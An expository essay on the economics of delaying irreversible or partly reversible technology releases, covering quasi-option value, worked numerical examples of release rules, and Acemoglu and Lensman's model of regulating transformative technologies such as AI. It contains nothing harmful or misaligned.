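# Partly Reversible Technology Releases and the Case for Waiting

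## What is the case for waiting, and what does it assume about irreversibility?

In economics, the case for waiting is that decision-makers should sometimes postpone an irreversible choice, even when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, because later information may show that it was a mistake. Two 1974 papers set out this argument, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on developing natural environments and one by Claude Henry on public works. Economists have since applied it to species loss, climate policy and firms' investments. It applies just as directly to releasing a new technology whose harms are still unknown. Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, give the example of new chemicals, many of which carry an unknown risk of cancer.

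Few releases are strictly irreversible, however. A government can order a recall or a phase-out, and engineers sometimes find a remedy, though all of this costs money, takes time and may fail. Such releases are partly reversible. How much of the case for waiting applies to them depends on the role irreversibility plays in the original argument, and on how that argument changes when a release is fully reversible.

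Release means making a technology available outside the control of its developers. A government can prevent release with a ban, which lasts until someone repeals it, or a pause, which ends on a set date or when a condition is met unless someone renews it. It can also permit a staged release, starting at a limited scale and widening or withdrawing it as evidence comes in. The pause is closest to what economists mean by waiting, since a planner who waits intends to decide again.

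### The argument of 1974

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed a complaint that studies of pollution damage treated a matter of probabilities as certain. They showed that in some important cases, uncertainty about environmental costs lowers the net benefit of the activity that causes them, so an efficient policy will restrict the activity somewhat.

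The model behind this result is small. In the version that Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, present, a planner decides how much of a tract of wild land to develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent. The planner knows what development yields in the first period but not what it yields in the second, which depends on an unknown quantity θ (the value, say, of some plant that grows only there). Write B₁ and B₂ for the benefits of the two periods, with 0 for land left wild and 1 for developed land, and E for an expected value. Three sums then matter:

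- Develop now: B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]
- Preserve now, expecting to learn nothing: B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}
- Preserve now, expecting to learn θ: B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

A planner who will learn θ can choose the better use of the land in each possible case and so gets the average of the best outcomes, while a planner who will learn nothing must choose one use in advance and gets the best of the average outcomes. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the best is never smaller than the best of the averages. The prospect of information can therefore raise the value of preserving the land but never lower it. It does not change the value of developing now, because a planner who has cleared the land cannot use the information.

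Quasi-option value is the value of later information to a planner who has kept the choice open by preserving rather than developing. Arrow and Fisher introduced it as a correction to ordinary practice. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that it works like a shadow tax on development, a notional charge that leads a planner who ignores future information to the same decision as one who accounts for it.

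Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made the same point with the example of a planned ring motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values take irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Henry called this the irreversibility effect. In its general form, someone who expects to learn more before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested this in an experiment and reported strong support. Their result is some evidence that people reason this way, although Henry's claim was about how a rational planner ought to choose.

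The argument thus assumes uncertainty about harm, information that arrives later, and a choice that nobody can undo. It does not require risk aversion or forbid irreversible acts. Arrow and Fisher said that irreversibility only reduces the benefits of an action, and that the planner must then weigh those reduced benefits against the costs in the usual way.

### A release in two periods

A numerical example makes the argument easier to follow. The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic comes from none of the works cited.

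In a simple two-period example, a technology yields a benefit b = 10 in each period of use. With probability μ = 0.2 it is harmful and also does damage d = 40 per period, for a net loss of 30 per period. The second period counts as much as the first (its weight, δ, is 1). After the first period, everyone learns whether the technology is harmful, even if no one has released it. This is called learning by waiting.

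Suppose that release is irreversible. The technology yields 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 per period on average, or 4 over both periods. Under the ordinary cost–benefit test, which compares releasing now with never releasing, the technology should be released because 4 is greater than 0.

A government that pauses the technology gets nothing in the first period. In the second, it permits release if the technology has turned out to be harmless and prohibits it otherwise. The technology is harmless with probability 0.8, in which case release yields 10, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, twice that of releasing now.

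This advantage comes entirely from what the government learns during the pause. If it expected to learn nothing, it would face the same odds in the second period as in the first, and would release for an expected value of 2. Waiting would then be worth 2, compared with 4 for releasing immediately, because the government would lose a period of use.

The advantage of waiting also depends on the chance of harm and on how much the government discounts the future. If the chance of harm were 0.1, immediate release would be worth 12 and waiting 9. The two are equal at a probability of one in seven, about 0.14, and below that the government should release at once even though it can never take the technology back. With the original odds, waiting is better as long as the second period counts for more than a third as much as the first.

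### Two values of being able to wait

Economists use two measures of the value of waiting, and their names are easy to confuse. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes them by comparing a planner's expected payoffs under different degrees of foresight. In the example, releasing now is worth 4, waiting with the prospect of learning is worth 8, waiting without it is worth 2, and never releasing is worth 0.

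The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to someone who waits, so 8 − 2 = 6.

The other number, the Dixit–Pindyck value, comes from the theory of investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) observed that most investment spending is largely irreversible, but that a firm can delay it while learning more about prices and costs. He and Avinash Dixit later built this into a general theory, in which the chance to invest resembles a financial option. The Dixit–Pindyck value is the best a planner can do when waiting is possible, minus the best the same planner can do when the choice is now or never. In the example, this is the larger of 4 and 8 minus the larger of 4 and 0, which is 4.

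Why 6 in one case and 4 in the other? The 6 takes as its starting point a planner who has waited in ignorance and can expect only 2. That planner has already paid for waiting, by giving up a period of use. The 4 takes as its starting point a planner who would otherwise have released at once. Traeger connects the two through what he calls the simple option value, the worth of still being able to act in the second period without having learned anything, here 2 − 0 = 2. Add this to the quasi-option value and subtract the net present value of releasing now, and the result is 6 + 2 − 4 = 4. (The formula needs a further term in cases where waiting is the worse choice.)

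Traeger's rule is that a planner should add the two option values together and act now only if immediate release has a net present value above that total. In this example, the planner should wait because the net present value is 4 and the two option values total 8. Leaving out the simple option value can change the decision. If the chance of harm were 0.15, the net present value of release would be 8 and the quasi-option value 4.5, so a planner who compared only these two would release. Including the simple option value of 4 raises the total to 8.5, slightly more than the net present value, so the planner should wait.

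The opposite mistake is to treat any positive quasi-option value as a reason to wait. When the chance of harm is 0.1, immediate release is clearly right and the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, but the quasi-option value is still 3. In 1985, Fisher and Hanemann traced a published dispute to the same confusion. The economist A. M. Freeman had denied that quasi-option value is always positive, and they replied that he had mistaken it for the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative.

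The term "quasi-option value" is still used loosely. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost–benefit analysis for environmental policy, defines it as the gain from waiting over the better of two immediate commitments, to develop or to preserve for ever. In the example, this definition gives 4, the same as the Dixit–Pindyck figure. In Traeger's strict sense, quasi-option value is 6.

The ordinary value of information is the best result with learning minus the best result without it, which in the example is 8 − 4 = 4. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value is a different quantity. Quasi-option value assumes that the planner has waited, and it is never smaller than the value of information, as Fisher and Hanemann prove in the 1989 paper.

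### What else the argument needs

The case for waiting assumes that information will arrive in time to change the choice. If delay cannot reduce the ignorance, OECD notes, there is nothing to gain from it. The case also assumes that the information can be had without the release. Fisher and Hanemann defend this assumption for wild land, where biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing its habitat. They concede to Freeman and others that if only development yields the information, the case for some development grows stronger. Whether a technology's harms show up before anyone uses it is a separate and harder question. Finally, the government has to act on what it learns. The 8 in the example depends on the government prohibiting a harmful technology in the second period and allowing a harmless one. If its pause becomes a permanent ban whatever the evidence,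 it gets 0, which is less than it would have had from releasing the technology without the information.

The original model also makes the choice all-or-nothing. Benefits rise in proportion to the amount of development, so a planner never gains by developing only partly. The example has the same property. If the government irreversibly releases the technology to a fraction s of its users in the first period, and to everyone in the second if it proves harmless, the expected value is 2s in the first period and 8 − 6s in the second, for a total of 8 − 4s. The total falls as s rises, so a staged release is worse than waiting.

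The result is less secure when benefits take other shapes. Hanemann warned that some of his conclusions need modification when the planner can choose any level of development. Mäler and Fisher prove that better information still favours less irreversible development now, provided that the benefits of the two periods add up and that each grows more slowly as development increases. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

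Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. The OECD points out that delaying climate controls avoids irrecoverable spending on measures that may prove unnecessary, but lets greenhouse gases accumulate, which is also irreversible. Delaying a medicine poses the same problem, because some patients will die before it arrives. In the example, delay loses only 2, the expected yield of one period. Where delay does lasting damage, the calculation has to include it, and the argument may then favour acting sooner.

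There is rather little evidence on how much this matters in practice. Mäler and Fisher describe a study of Khao Yai National Park in Thailand that compared two plans for four plots of land over three periods. One plan replaced uncertain future benefits with their expected values, and the other allowed for learning at the start of each period. The plans agreed on three plots. On the fourth, the plan without learning called for permanent development, which would halve the local parkland, while the plan with learning called for preservation. The option value was only 1.6 per cent of the site's total value, but it was enough to change the decision on that plot.

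In 1989, Fisher and Hanemann worked through a partly hypothetical case involving a wild relative of maize from a Mexican mountain range that might be used to breed a perennial crop. On their assumptions, the future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.76 billion from preserving it. The option value was still $0.33 billion, so developing the land right away made sense only if the immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

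However, the OECD reports a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than valuing the forest correctly. The same chapter cites a 2000 calculation by Justus Wesseler that found a positive value in postponing genetically modified crops in Europe, the closest of these cases to a technology release. All of the cases rely on probabilities that the researchers had to assume, so they are better evidence that quasi-option value can change a decision than that it usually does.

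### Release without irreversibility

Suppose the government in the example can withdraw the technology completely and at no cost. Releasing it in the first period has an expected value of 2. If the technology proves harmful, the government withdraws it and gets 0 in the second period instead of −30; otherwise it leaves the technology in use and gets 10. The second period is therefore worth 8 on average, the same as after a pause, and the expected total is 10. Withdrawal prevents further damage but does not repair the damage from the first period, which is already included in the 2.

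| Plan | First period | Second period | Total | Total if nobody learned anything | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, irreversible | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Release, reversible at no cost | 2 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Information is worth 6 to a government that waited and nothing to one that released irreversibly, and this difference produces the bias towards waiting. A government that can undo its release also gains 6 from the information, so the quasi-option value of waiting is still 6 but is no longer a reason to wait. The only remaining difference is the 2 that the technology yields on average in the first period, which favours release.

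Mäler and Fisher state that if a planner can later reverse a decision completely and at no cost, the planner need not consider the prospect of more information. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* gives the corresponding result for firms. When investment is reversible, uncertainty has no effect on its timing, and a firm need only compare its current net revenue with the current cost of its capital.

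Some releases are unwise even if they can be reversed. If the chance of harm were 0.3, the technology would lose 2 on average in the first period, and releasing it with the option of free withdrawal would yield a total of 5, against 7 for waiting. The government should wait in this case even if it expected no new information, because the first period has an expected loss. With free withdrawal, waiting is better when the probability of harm is above one in four, the point at which expected damage equals expected benefit. For an irreversible release, the threshold is one in seven. Between these two probabilities, where the example's 0.2 falls, the government should wait if the release is irreversible but not if it can withdraw freely. A government that can undo only part of a release gets only part of the 6 that free withdrawal adds in the example.

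## How does the case for waiting change when a release can be partly undone?

A government that withdraws a harmful technology rarely gets back to where it would have been without the release. The residual loss, L, is the loss that people still suffer in each later period after the best available reversal. In the example, a harmful technology does damage of 40 per period and yields a benefit of 10, so L is 30 if nobody can undo the release. L is 0 if the government can withdraw the technology completely and at no cost, and between 0 and 30 if the release is partly reversible.

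### What goes into the residual loss

A reversal can fail outright. If a recall works with probability p and otherwise changes nothing, the average L is 30 × (1 − p). If p is 2/3, the average L is 10.

A reversal can also stop only part of the harm. If the government removes the technology from a share s of its users, L is 30 × (1 − s). The loss is larger when withdrawal ends the whole benefit but leaves damage behind, as when a prohibited chemical stays in the soil. If s is now the share of the harm that withdrawal stops, the government loses the benefit of 10 and still bears 40 × (1 − s), so it has no reason to withdraw unless s is above a quarter. Lasting injuries are a similar case, because people injured in the first period are still ill in the second even if nobody uses the technology any more.

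Compensation, disposal and policing also cost money, and a cost of c in each later period adds c to L. Finally, reversal takes time. If it takes effect only after a fraction t of the later period has passed, the harm continues at the full rate until then, and L is 30t.

Together, for the simple case in which benefit and damage end together, these give:

L = 30 × [1 − p × s × (1 − t)] + c

The formula assumes that p, s and t are unrelated and that the government pays c whether or not the recall works. L cannot exceed 30, because a government can leave a harmful technology in use if withdrawing it would cost more than it saves.

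Small shortfalls in a recall add up quickly. A recall that is 90 per cent likely to work, reaches 90 per cent of users and takes effect a tenth of the way into the period leaves L at about 8.1, more than a quarter of the original loss, before counting the cost of the recall itself. All of these figures have to describe the case in which the technology turns out to be harmful, because a product that is ordinarily easy to withdraw may be much harder to withdraw when its harm comes from people who want to keep using it.

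### Irreversibility in philosophy, law and ecological economics

Other disciplines classify irreversibility differently. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, the philosopher Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible". For each, he asks what kind of thing the word applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 papers on environmental change that made substantive use of these concepts and found that about three-quarters gave no definition. They separate a "relative" sense, in which a change can't be reversed within some timescale that matters to people but perhaps could be over a longer one, from a "categorical" sense, in which no reversal is possible, as with extinction. Relative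 irreversibility depends on how long reversal takes, and the same change can have a large L for a government that plans for thirty years and a small L for one that plans for a thousand.

The account closest to L comes from ecological economics. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". Reversibility comes in degrees, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale, and depends on how long the impacts last, the cost of revoking the action, and substitutability. The first two correspond to t and c. Substitutability bears on s because it determines what counts as stopping the harm. A town that loses its well to contamination and gets piped water recovers the well's function but not the well itself. How much of the harm remains depends on how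 much weight people give to each, so two governments that agree on the facts may still disagree about L. Verbruggen treats doubt as a separate dimension of the decision, and p would belong there.

Lawyers have long worked with a related idea. An American court will refuse a preliminary injunction unless the plaintiff shows that irreparable harm is likely, and the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to report any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein examines both in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). He notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, since time does not run backwards, and suggests that irreversibility may be a continuum, measured by how much a reversal would cost. He adds that permanence alone does not justify an injunction, because the harm must also be serious. Losing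 a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special precautions. L already accounts for this, since a permanent but trivial harm gives a small L. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) also counts a loss as irreparable when people can do something to restore the previous state but not enough, which is the case of s below 1.

L cannot express Sunstein's other conception of irreversibility. When people call the extinction of a species irreversible, he argues, they often mean that the species is unique and that its value does not lie on the same scale as money, whereas L is in the same units as the benefit b. Someone who holds this view about a particular harm will not accept a small L as an answer, so the rule that follows applies only to harms that a planner is willing to weigh against benefits.

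### The release rule

Suppose, as before, that people learn by waiting. A government that releases now gets b − μd on average in the first period. In the second it gets b if the technology is harmless and loses L if it is harmful:

- Release now: (b − μd) + δ × [(1 − μ)b − μL]
- Wait, then decide: δ × (1 − μ)b

The term δ(1 − μ)b appears in both and cancels. What remains is the rule that the government should release now only if

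b − μd > δμL

The left side is what the technology yields on average while nobody knows whether it is harmful. The right side is the expected residual loss, weighted by the importance of the later period. In the example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.2 × L, so they are equal when L is 10. The table also shows that waiting is worth 40 when the later period weighs five times as much (δ = 5).

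| L | Share of the loss reversed | Release now, δ = 1 | Wait, δ = 1 | Release now, δ = 5 | Wait, δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 4 | 8 | 12 | 40 |
| 20 | 33% | 6 | 8 | 22 | 40 |
| 10 | 67% | 8 | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| 5 | 83% | 9 | 8 | 37 | 40 |
| 2 | 93% | 9.6 | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 8 | 42 | 40 |

When the two periods count equally, the government should release at once if it can reverse more than two-thirds of the loss. The recall described above, with an L of 8.1, is just good enough, but a running cost of 2 would raise L to 10.1 and make waiting better. When the future counts five times as much, the break-even L falls to 2, and the government must be able to reverse about 93 per cent of the loss. If p, s and 1 − t were all equal and the recall cost nothing, each would have to be nearly 98 per cent.

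The requirement tightens as the future counts for more, because the gain from releasing early stays the same while the loss from an irreversible release grows. A perfectly reversible release beats waiting by 2 at any δ, but an irreversible one falls short by 4 when δ is 1 and by 28 when δ is 5.

A longer future means a recall must be more likely to succeed, but it does not change the tolerable delay or one-off cost. The rule can be rearranged to require that the total later loss, δL, stay below (b − μd)/μ, which is 10 in the example. If δ is 5 because there are five later periods, a recall that always works but takes a third of a period still causes a total loss of exactly 10, as does a one-off cost of 10. But the necessary chance of success rises from 67 to 93 per cent, because a failed recall does harm in every later period. If δ is instead 5 because five times as many people will be using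 the technology, a delay harms five times as many people, and the tolerable delay shrinks to a fifteenth of a period.

The chance of harm matters at least as much as how well the release can be reversed. When δ is 1, a government facing a 0.15 probability of harm can accept an L of almost 27, but at 0.24 it can accept an L of less than 2. Reversibility changes the decision only when the probability is between the thresholds already found, one in seven and one in four. Giving the future more weight widens this range, and when δ is 5 the lower limit falls to one in nineteen.

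When μ is above one in four, b is smaller than μd and the left side of the rule is negative. The right side cannot be negative, so no degree of reversibility justifies an early release as long as time alone reveals the harm.

Comparing release only with never releasing makes it easy to overlook that waiting may be better than both. In the earlier case of a 0.3 probability, the option to withdraw raises the value of release from −4 to 5, which is better than never releasing but less than the 7 from waiting. An advocate who argues that a product is worth releasing because regulators can always recall it may be right that releasing is better than a ban, but wrong that it should be released now.

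### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

The example has one decision, one piece of news and a technology that never improves. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman relaxed all three conditions. They had generative AI in mind, but their model would suit any general-purpose technology whose misuse might be hard to stop.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the economy has many sectors, and each uses either an old technology or a new one. A sector produces O per year with the old technology and αN with the new one, where N is the new technology's quality and α is how well it suits the sector. O grows at a rate gₒ and N at a faster rate gₙ. People are risk neutral and discount future output at a rate ρ, which must be larger than gₙ because otherwise future output would have infinite present value.

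The new technology has probability μ of being the kind that leads to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If it is, the disaster arrives at random, at a rate of λ per year. Until then, a harmful technology looks just like a harmless one. Each year without a disaster is therefore mild evidence of safety, and by Bayes' rule μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). If μ starts at 0.2 and λ is 0.05, so that a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, μ falls to 0.13 after ten years without one and to 0.05 after thirty.

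Once the disaster arrives, each sector using the new technology suffers damage of hN per year, where h varies by sector. Each sector has probability η of being unable to return to the old technology, in which case it suffers this damage forever. Otherwise, it switches back immediately. In the main version of the model, h is at least as large as α, so a sector that cannot switch back produces no net value, and every sector that can switch back should do so.

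Before a disaster, the planner should use the new technology in a sector if and only if

αN − O > μλ × η × [O/(ρ − gₒ) + (h − α)N/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from the new technology this year. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that the disaster arrives, η is the chance that the sector cannot get out, and the bracket is the loss from being stuck. That loss is the old output the sector will never produce again, plus the amount by which damage exceeds output, both discounted over an infinite future.

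The condition has the same form as the release rule, with the chance μλ in place of μ and η times the bracket in place of δL. It has no term like μd, the damage done before anyone knows, because here the disaster itself reveals the danger and reversible sectors abandon the new technology at once. If η were zero, the right side would be zero and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology outperforms the old.

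Over time N pulls ahead of O and μ falls, so every sector eventually meets the condition if no disaster comes. If sectors differ only in h, the least dangerous adopt first. Each sector still switches once and completely, as in the two-period example, so adoption is gradual only because sectors differ. Gradual adoption keeps the more dangerous sectors from being exposed while time passes, but it doesn't help society learn faster, because in this model the disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors have adopted.

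Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a discount rate of 4 per cent, old technology that grows at 2 per cent, damages of one to five times a sector's output, and an η of 0.5. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. They chose the 0.5 as an illustration and cite no evidence for it. Putting smaller values into their formula, with everything else unchanged, gives the following (the arithmetic is not theirs):

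| Chance that a sector cannot switch back (η) | Years to full adoption, growth of 2.6% | Years to full adoption, growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 9 |

A lower η shortens the wait considerably but does not remove it. The faster-growing technology takes longer to spread at every value of η, even though it offers more.

Private firms would adopt sooner than the planner. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a firm bears only part of the damage its sector does, so the right side of the condition is smaller for the firm. Sectors may also adopt in the wrong order, since the ones most dangerous to society need not be the ones most dangerous to their own firms. A tax on use can bring firms' choices in line with the planner's if it differs by sector, and the right tax rises in proportion to η. A uniform tax cannot change the order of adoption. Acemoglu and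 Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with damages below some cutoff choose freely and the rest may not use the technology until a set date. This amounts to a pause for the most dangerous sectors, and they prove that some version of it always improves on no regulation when firms bear less than the full damage.

### Why faster growth can stop adoption

Consider a sector whose damage would be three times its output (h = 3, with α = 1), in the thirtieth quiet year. If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent, it is by then about 20 per cent better than the old, so switching gains 0.2 years of old output each year. Being stuck would lose 221 years of old output. With the chance of a disaster at about 0.26 per cent a year, the sector should switch only if η is below about 0.34.

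At a growth rate of 3.8 per cent, the yearly gain is 0.72, more than three times as large. But the loss from being stuck rises eightfold, to about 1,766, because the damage grows almost as fast as people discount it. The sector should switch only if η is below 0.15.

As gₙ approaches ρ, the yearly gain stays finite while the loss, (h − α)N/(ρ − gₙ), grows without limit. Multiplying that loss by any positive η, even one in a million, still leaves it unlimited. In the limit no sector with h above α should adopt, and since the model assumes that h is never below α, adoption falls to zero. Acemoglu and Lensman's intuition is that if no disaster comes, the benefits of such a technology are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them, while a disaster would do enormous damage.

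A smaller η postpones this collapse but does not prevent it. With η at 0.5 and growth at 3.9 per cent, about 7 or 8 per cent of sectors should have adopted by year 30. With η at 0.01, all of them should have, and adoption falls below half only when growth is within about 0.01 percentage points of the discount rate. Faster growth also speeds adoption at first, because it widens the gap in quality. In the calibration with η at 0.5, the first sectors adopt the faster technology after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18, and the slower one is ahead in adoption only from about year 22.

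### How much rests on the assumptions

The collapse depends on damage that grows with the technology and exceeds its output. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption for AI by arguing, for example, that a system that writes better will also produce more harmful disinformation. For sectors where the damage is smaller than the output, they prove that the result reverses and faster growth speeds adoption, although adoption remains gradual. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023), the working paper that preceded the article, also solves the case in which damage is fixed regardless of the technology's quality. There, too, a faster-growing technology should spread sooner. Adoption tends to start slowly and then accelerate when sectors differ in the damage they risk, but learning pushes the adoption curve toward the opposite shape when they differ in how much they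 benefit.

The growth rates are based on a McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points to annual growth. The faster case adds 1.8 points, which puts growth only 0.2 points below the discount rate, so the figure of almost 60 years partly reflects how close growth is to the model's limit. The top of the forecast would put growth at 5.6 per cent, above the discount rate, where the model yields no result. A higher discount rate would raise the growth rate at which the model stops working.

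Both this model and the two-period rule assume a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about average outcomes. Such a planner treats a one-in-three chance that a recall fails completely the same as a certainty that it leaves a third of the harm, and doesn't care whether sectors get stuck one by one or all together. Many people would find the chance of total failure worse. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this limitation and point to work by the economist Charles Jones, in which the degree of risk aversion strongly affects how much danger is worth accepting for growth.

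Their planner also learns nothing from the technology's use. They call this a simplification and concede that early adoption might raise the risk or teach people how to use a technology safely, a possibility that the economist Joshua Gans has modelled.

The most restrictive assumption about partial reversibility is that η is the only way a reversal can fall short. A sector either escapes at once, completely and at no cost, or never escapes, and its chances of escape do not worsen the longer it has used the technology. Of the elements of L, only p is present. The result that any positive η stops adoption depends on stuck sectors staying stuck forever. Suppose instead that the sector described above, with growth at 3.8 per cent and η at 0.5, would be stuck for only ten years. The loss from being stuck would then be about 43 instead of 1,766, and the expected loss would fall from about 2.3 per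 year to 0.06, far below the gain of 0.72. The loss stays finite however close the growth rate comes to the discount rate, so a long delay in escaping slows adoption but does not stop it. A one-off cost of switching back would also be finite, but it can do more than add to L if good news may follow bad, because a government then has to consider that it might want the technology again.

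## Why can a small cost of reversal still justify a long wait?

A government that withdraws a technology after bad news may want it back after better news, and would then pay for both the withdrawal and a second release. Firms face this problem whenever demand for their products rises and falls, and economists have calculated how much a cost of reversal should delay a firm's investment. Even a very small cost can justify waiting for years if news keeps arriving, but usually not if news arrives only once.

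### One option gained and one lost

*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995) describes a firm that buys machinery without knowing what it will earn in the next period. Once the firm finds out, it can sell machines, usually for less than it paid, or buy more, possibly at a higher price.

A naive investor would value a machine by adding up its expected earnings, as if the firm could never buy or sell again. Abel and colleagues point out that this is common practice, and they correct it as follows:

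value of buying now = naive value + δ × (option to sell later) − δ × (option to buy later)

The option to sell is worth the average amount by which the resale price exceeds the machine's later earnings, counting zero when it doesn't. The option to buy is worth the average amount by which those earnings exceed the later purchase price, again counting zero when they don't. A firm that buys now gains the option to sell but gives up the option to buy later. It should buy now if the machine's value, corrected for both options, is at least today's price.

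The release example has the same structure. The naive value of a release is 4. The option to withdraw saves 30 − L if the technology is harmful, which has probability 0.2, so it adds 0.2 × (30 − L). A government that releases now gives up the option to release in the second period, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The table shows the value of releasing now minus the value of waiting.

| | No later chance to release | Release still possible next period |
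|---|---|---|
| Irreversible (L = 30) | 4 | 4 − 8 = −4 |
| Half reversible (L = 15) | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7 − 8 = −1 |
| Fully reversible (L = 0) | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

In the first column, the government should release whatever the value of L, even if it can never take the technology back. Waiting is worthwhile only because the government can release later. Irreversibility matters because it removes the option to withdraw, which would otherwise offset the value of being able to release later. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, make the same point about firms and criticise the earlier literature, including their own work, for focusing on irreversibility. Most formal models had assumed that investment was completely irreversible and that waiting cost nothing, so nobody could tell which assumption caused the delay.

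Anyone arguing for a pause therefore has to show that the government will be able to decide again later. If the developer would abandon the product rather than wait, the government has only one chance to decide, and the ordinary cost–benefit test applies even if the release is irreversible.

Abel and colleagues also show that raising the resale price by one unit raises the value of buying now by δ times the probability that the firm will want to sell. In the release example, reducing L by one unit likewise adds δμ, or 0.2, to the value of releasing now. Neither effect can be larger than δ, so a small cost of reversal has a small effect in a two-period model.

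Greater uncertainty does not always favour waiting, because it makes the option to withdraw more valuable as well as the option to release later. Suppose the possible damage in the example rises from 40 to 60 while its probability falls from 0.2 to 0.133, so that the average damage stays the same. When L is 0, each option gains 0.67, and releasing now is still better than waiting by 2. When release is irreversible, only the option to release later gains value, and the advantage of waiting grows from 4 to 4.67.

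The size of the worst outcomes may not affect the decision to wait. A firm that will sell its machines after bad news gets the same resale price however bad the news is, so making the worst cases worse does not change its decision to invest. This holds for a technology release only if withdrawal stops the harm completely and the cost of reversal, L, is fixed. Even then, the damage done before withdrawal counts. If a recall reaches only some users, L grows with the severity of the harm, so the worst cases matter.

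### The range of inaction

Firms usually get news continuously and can buy and sell many times. In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility*, Abel and Eberly (1995) work out when such a firm should buy and sell capital if it sells for less than it pays. The firm should buy when an extra unit of capital would earn more than an upper limit, sell when its last unit earns less than a lower limit, and otherwise do nothing. They calculate that even when purchase and resale prices are close, both limits are nearer to those of a firm that can never sell than to those of a firm that can sell without loss.

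*The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* gives a simple example. A project costs $1 million, produces 10 million units a year forever and has no running costs. The interest rate is 10 per cent, and the price of the product fluctuates. If the firm can always get its $1 million back, it should operate whenever the price is above 1 cent, because at that price a year's revenue just covers a year's interest. If it can recover only 98 per cent, it should wait until the price reaches about 1.2 cents and sell when it falls to about 0.8 cents.

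The table below shows solutions to the paper's equations for other resale prices. These calculations are not from the paper. Prices are scaled so that 1 cent equals 100. The last column shows the average time a firm waits if the price starts at 100 and grows by an average of 9 per cent a year, the rate used in the paper's valuation.

| Loss on resale | Firm invests when price reaches | Firm sells when price falls to | Average wait, years |
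|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 108 | 91 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 117 | 81 | 3.2 |
| 2% | 121 | 76 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 133 | 56 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 143 | 19 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 143 | never | 7.2 |

A loss of 2 per cent on reversal has half the effect of a total loss on the price at which the firm invests, and a loss of 10 per cent has more than three-quarters of it. Beyond 50 per cent, the entry price hardly changes. A firm that can recover almost nothing would therefore invest at nearly the same price if it could recover half, although the price at which it would leave would change a great deal.

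A firm facing a price of exactly 100 gains nothing by starting at once, because its revenue only covers its interest, so any cost of reversal is enough to make it wait. If the price is a little above 100, the firm gives up a little profit each year by waiting, and the higher the price, the more it gives up. A price that moves at random also takes about four times as long to travel twice as far. The total profit lost to waiting therefore grows roughly with the cube of the distance from 100. The firm weighs this loss against the cost of reversal, so the price rise it waits for grows with the cube root of that cost. Cutting the loss on reversal from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent only halves the rise in the entry price, from 17 to 8. The cube-root approximation is good for small costs but breaks down for large ones.

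Economists call the gap between the two prices the range of inaction. Avinash Dixit described it in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) for firms that pay to enter a market and lose the money when they leave. Within the range, a firm should carry on if it has already invested and wait if it has not. A price of 100 falls within the range when the loss on resale is 2 per cent. Similarly, a government may be right to leave a product on the market that it would be wrong to release today, so its failure to withdraw the product does not prove that the release was a good idea.

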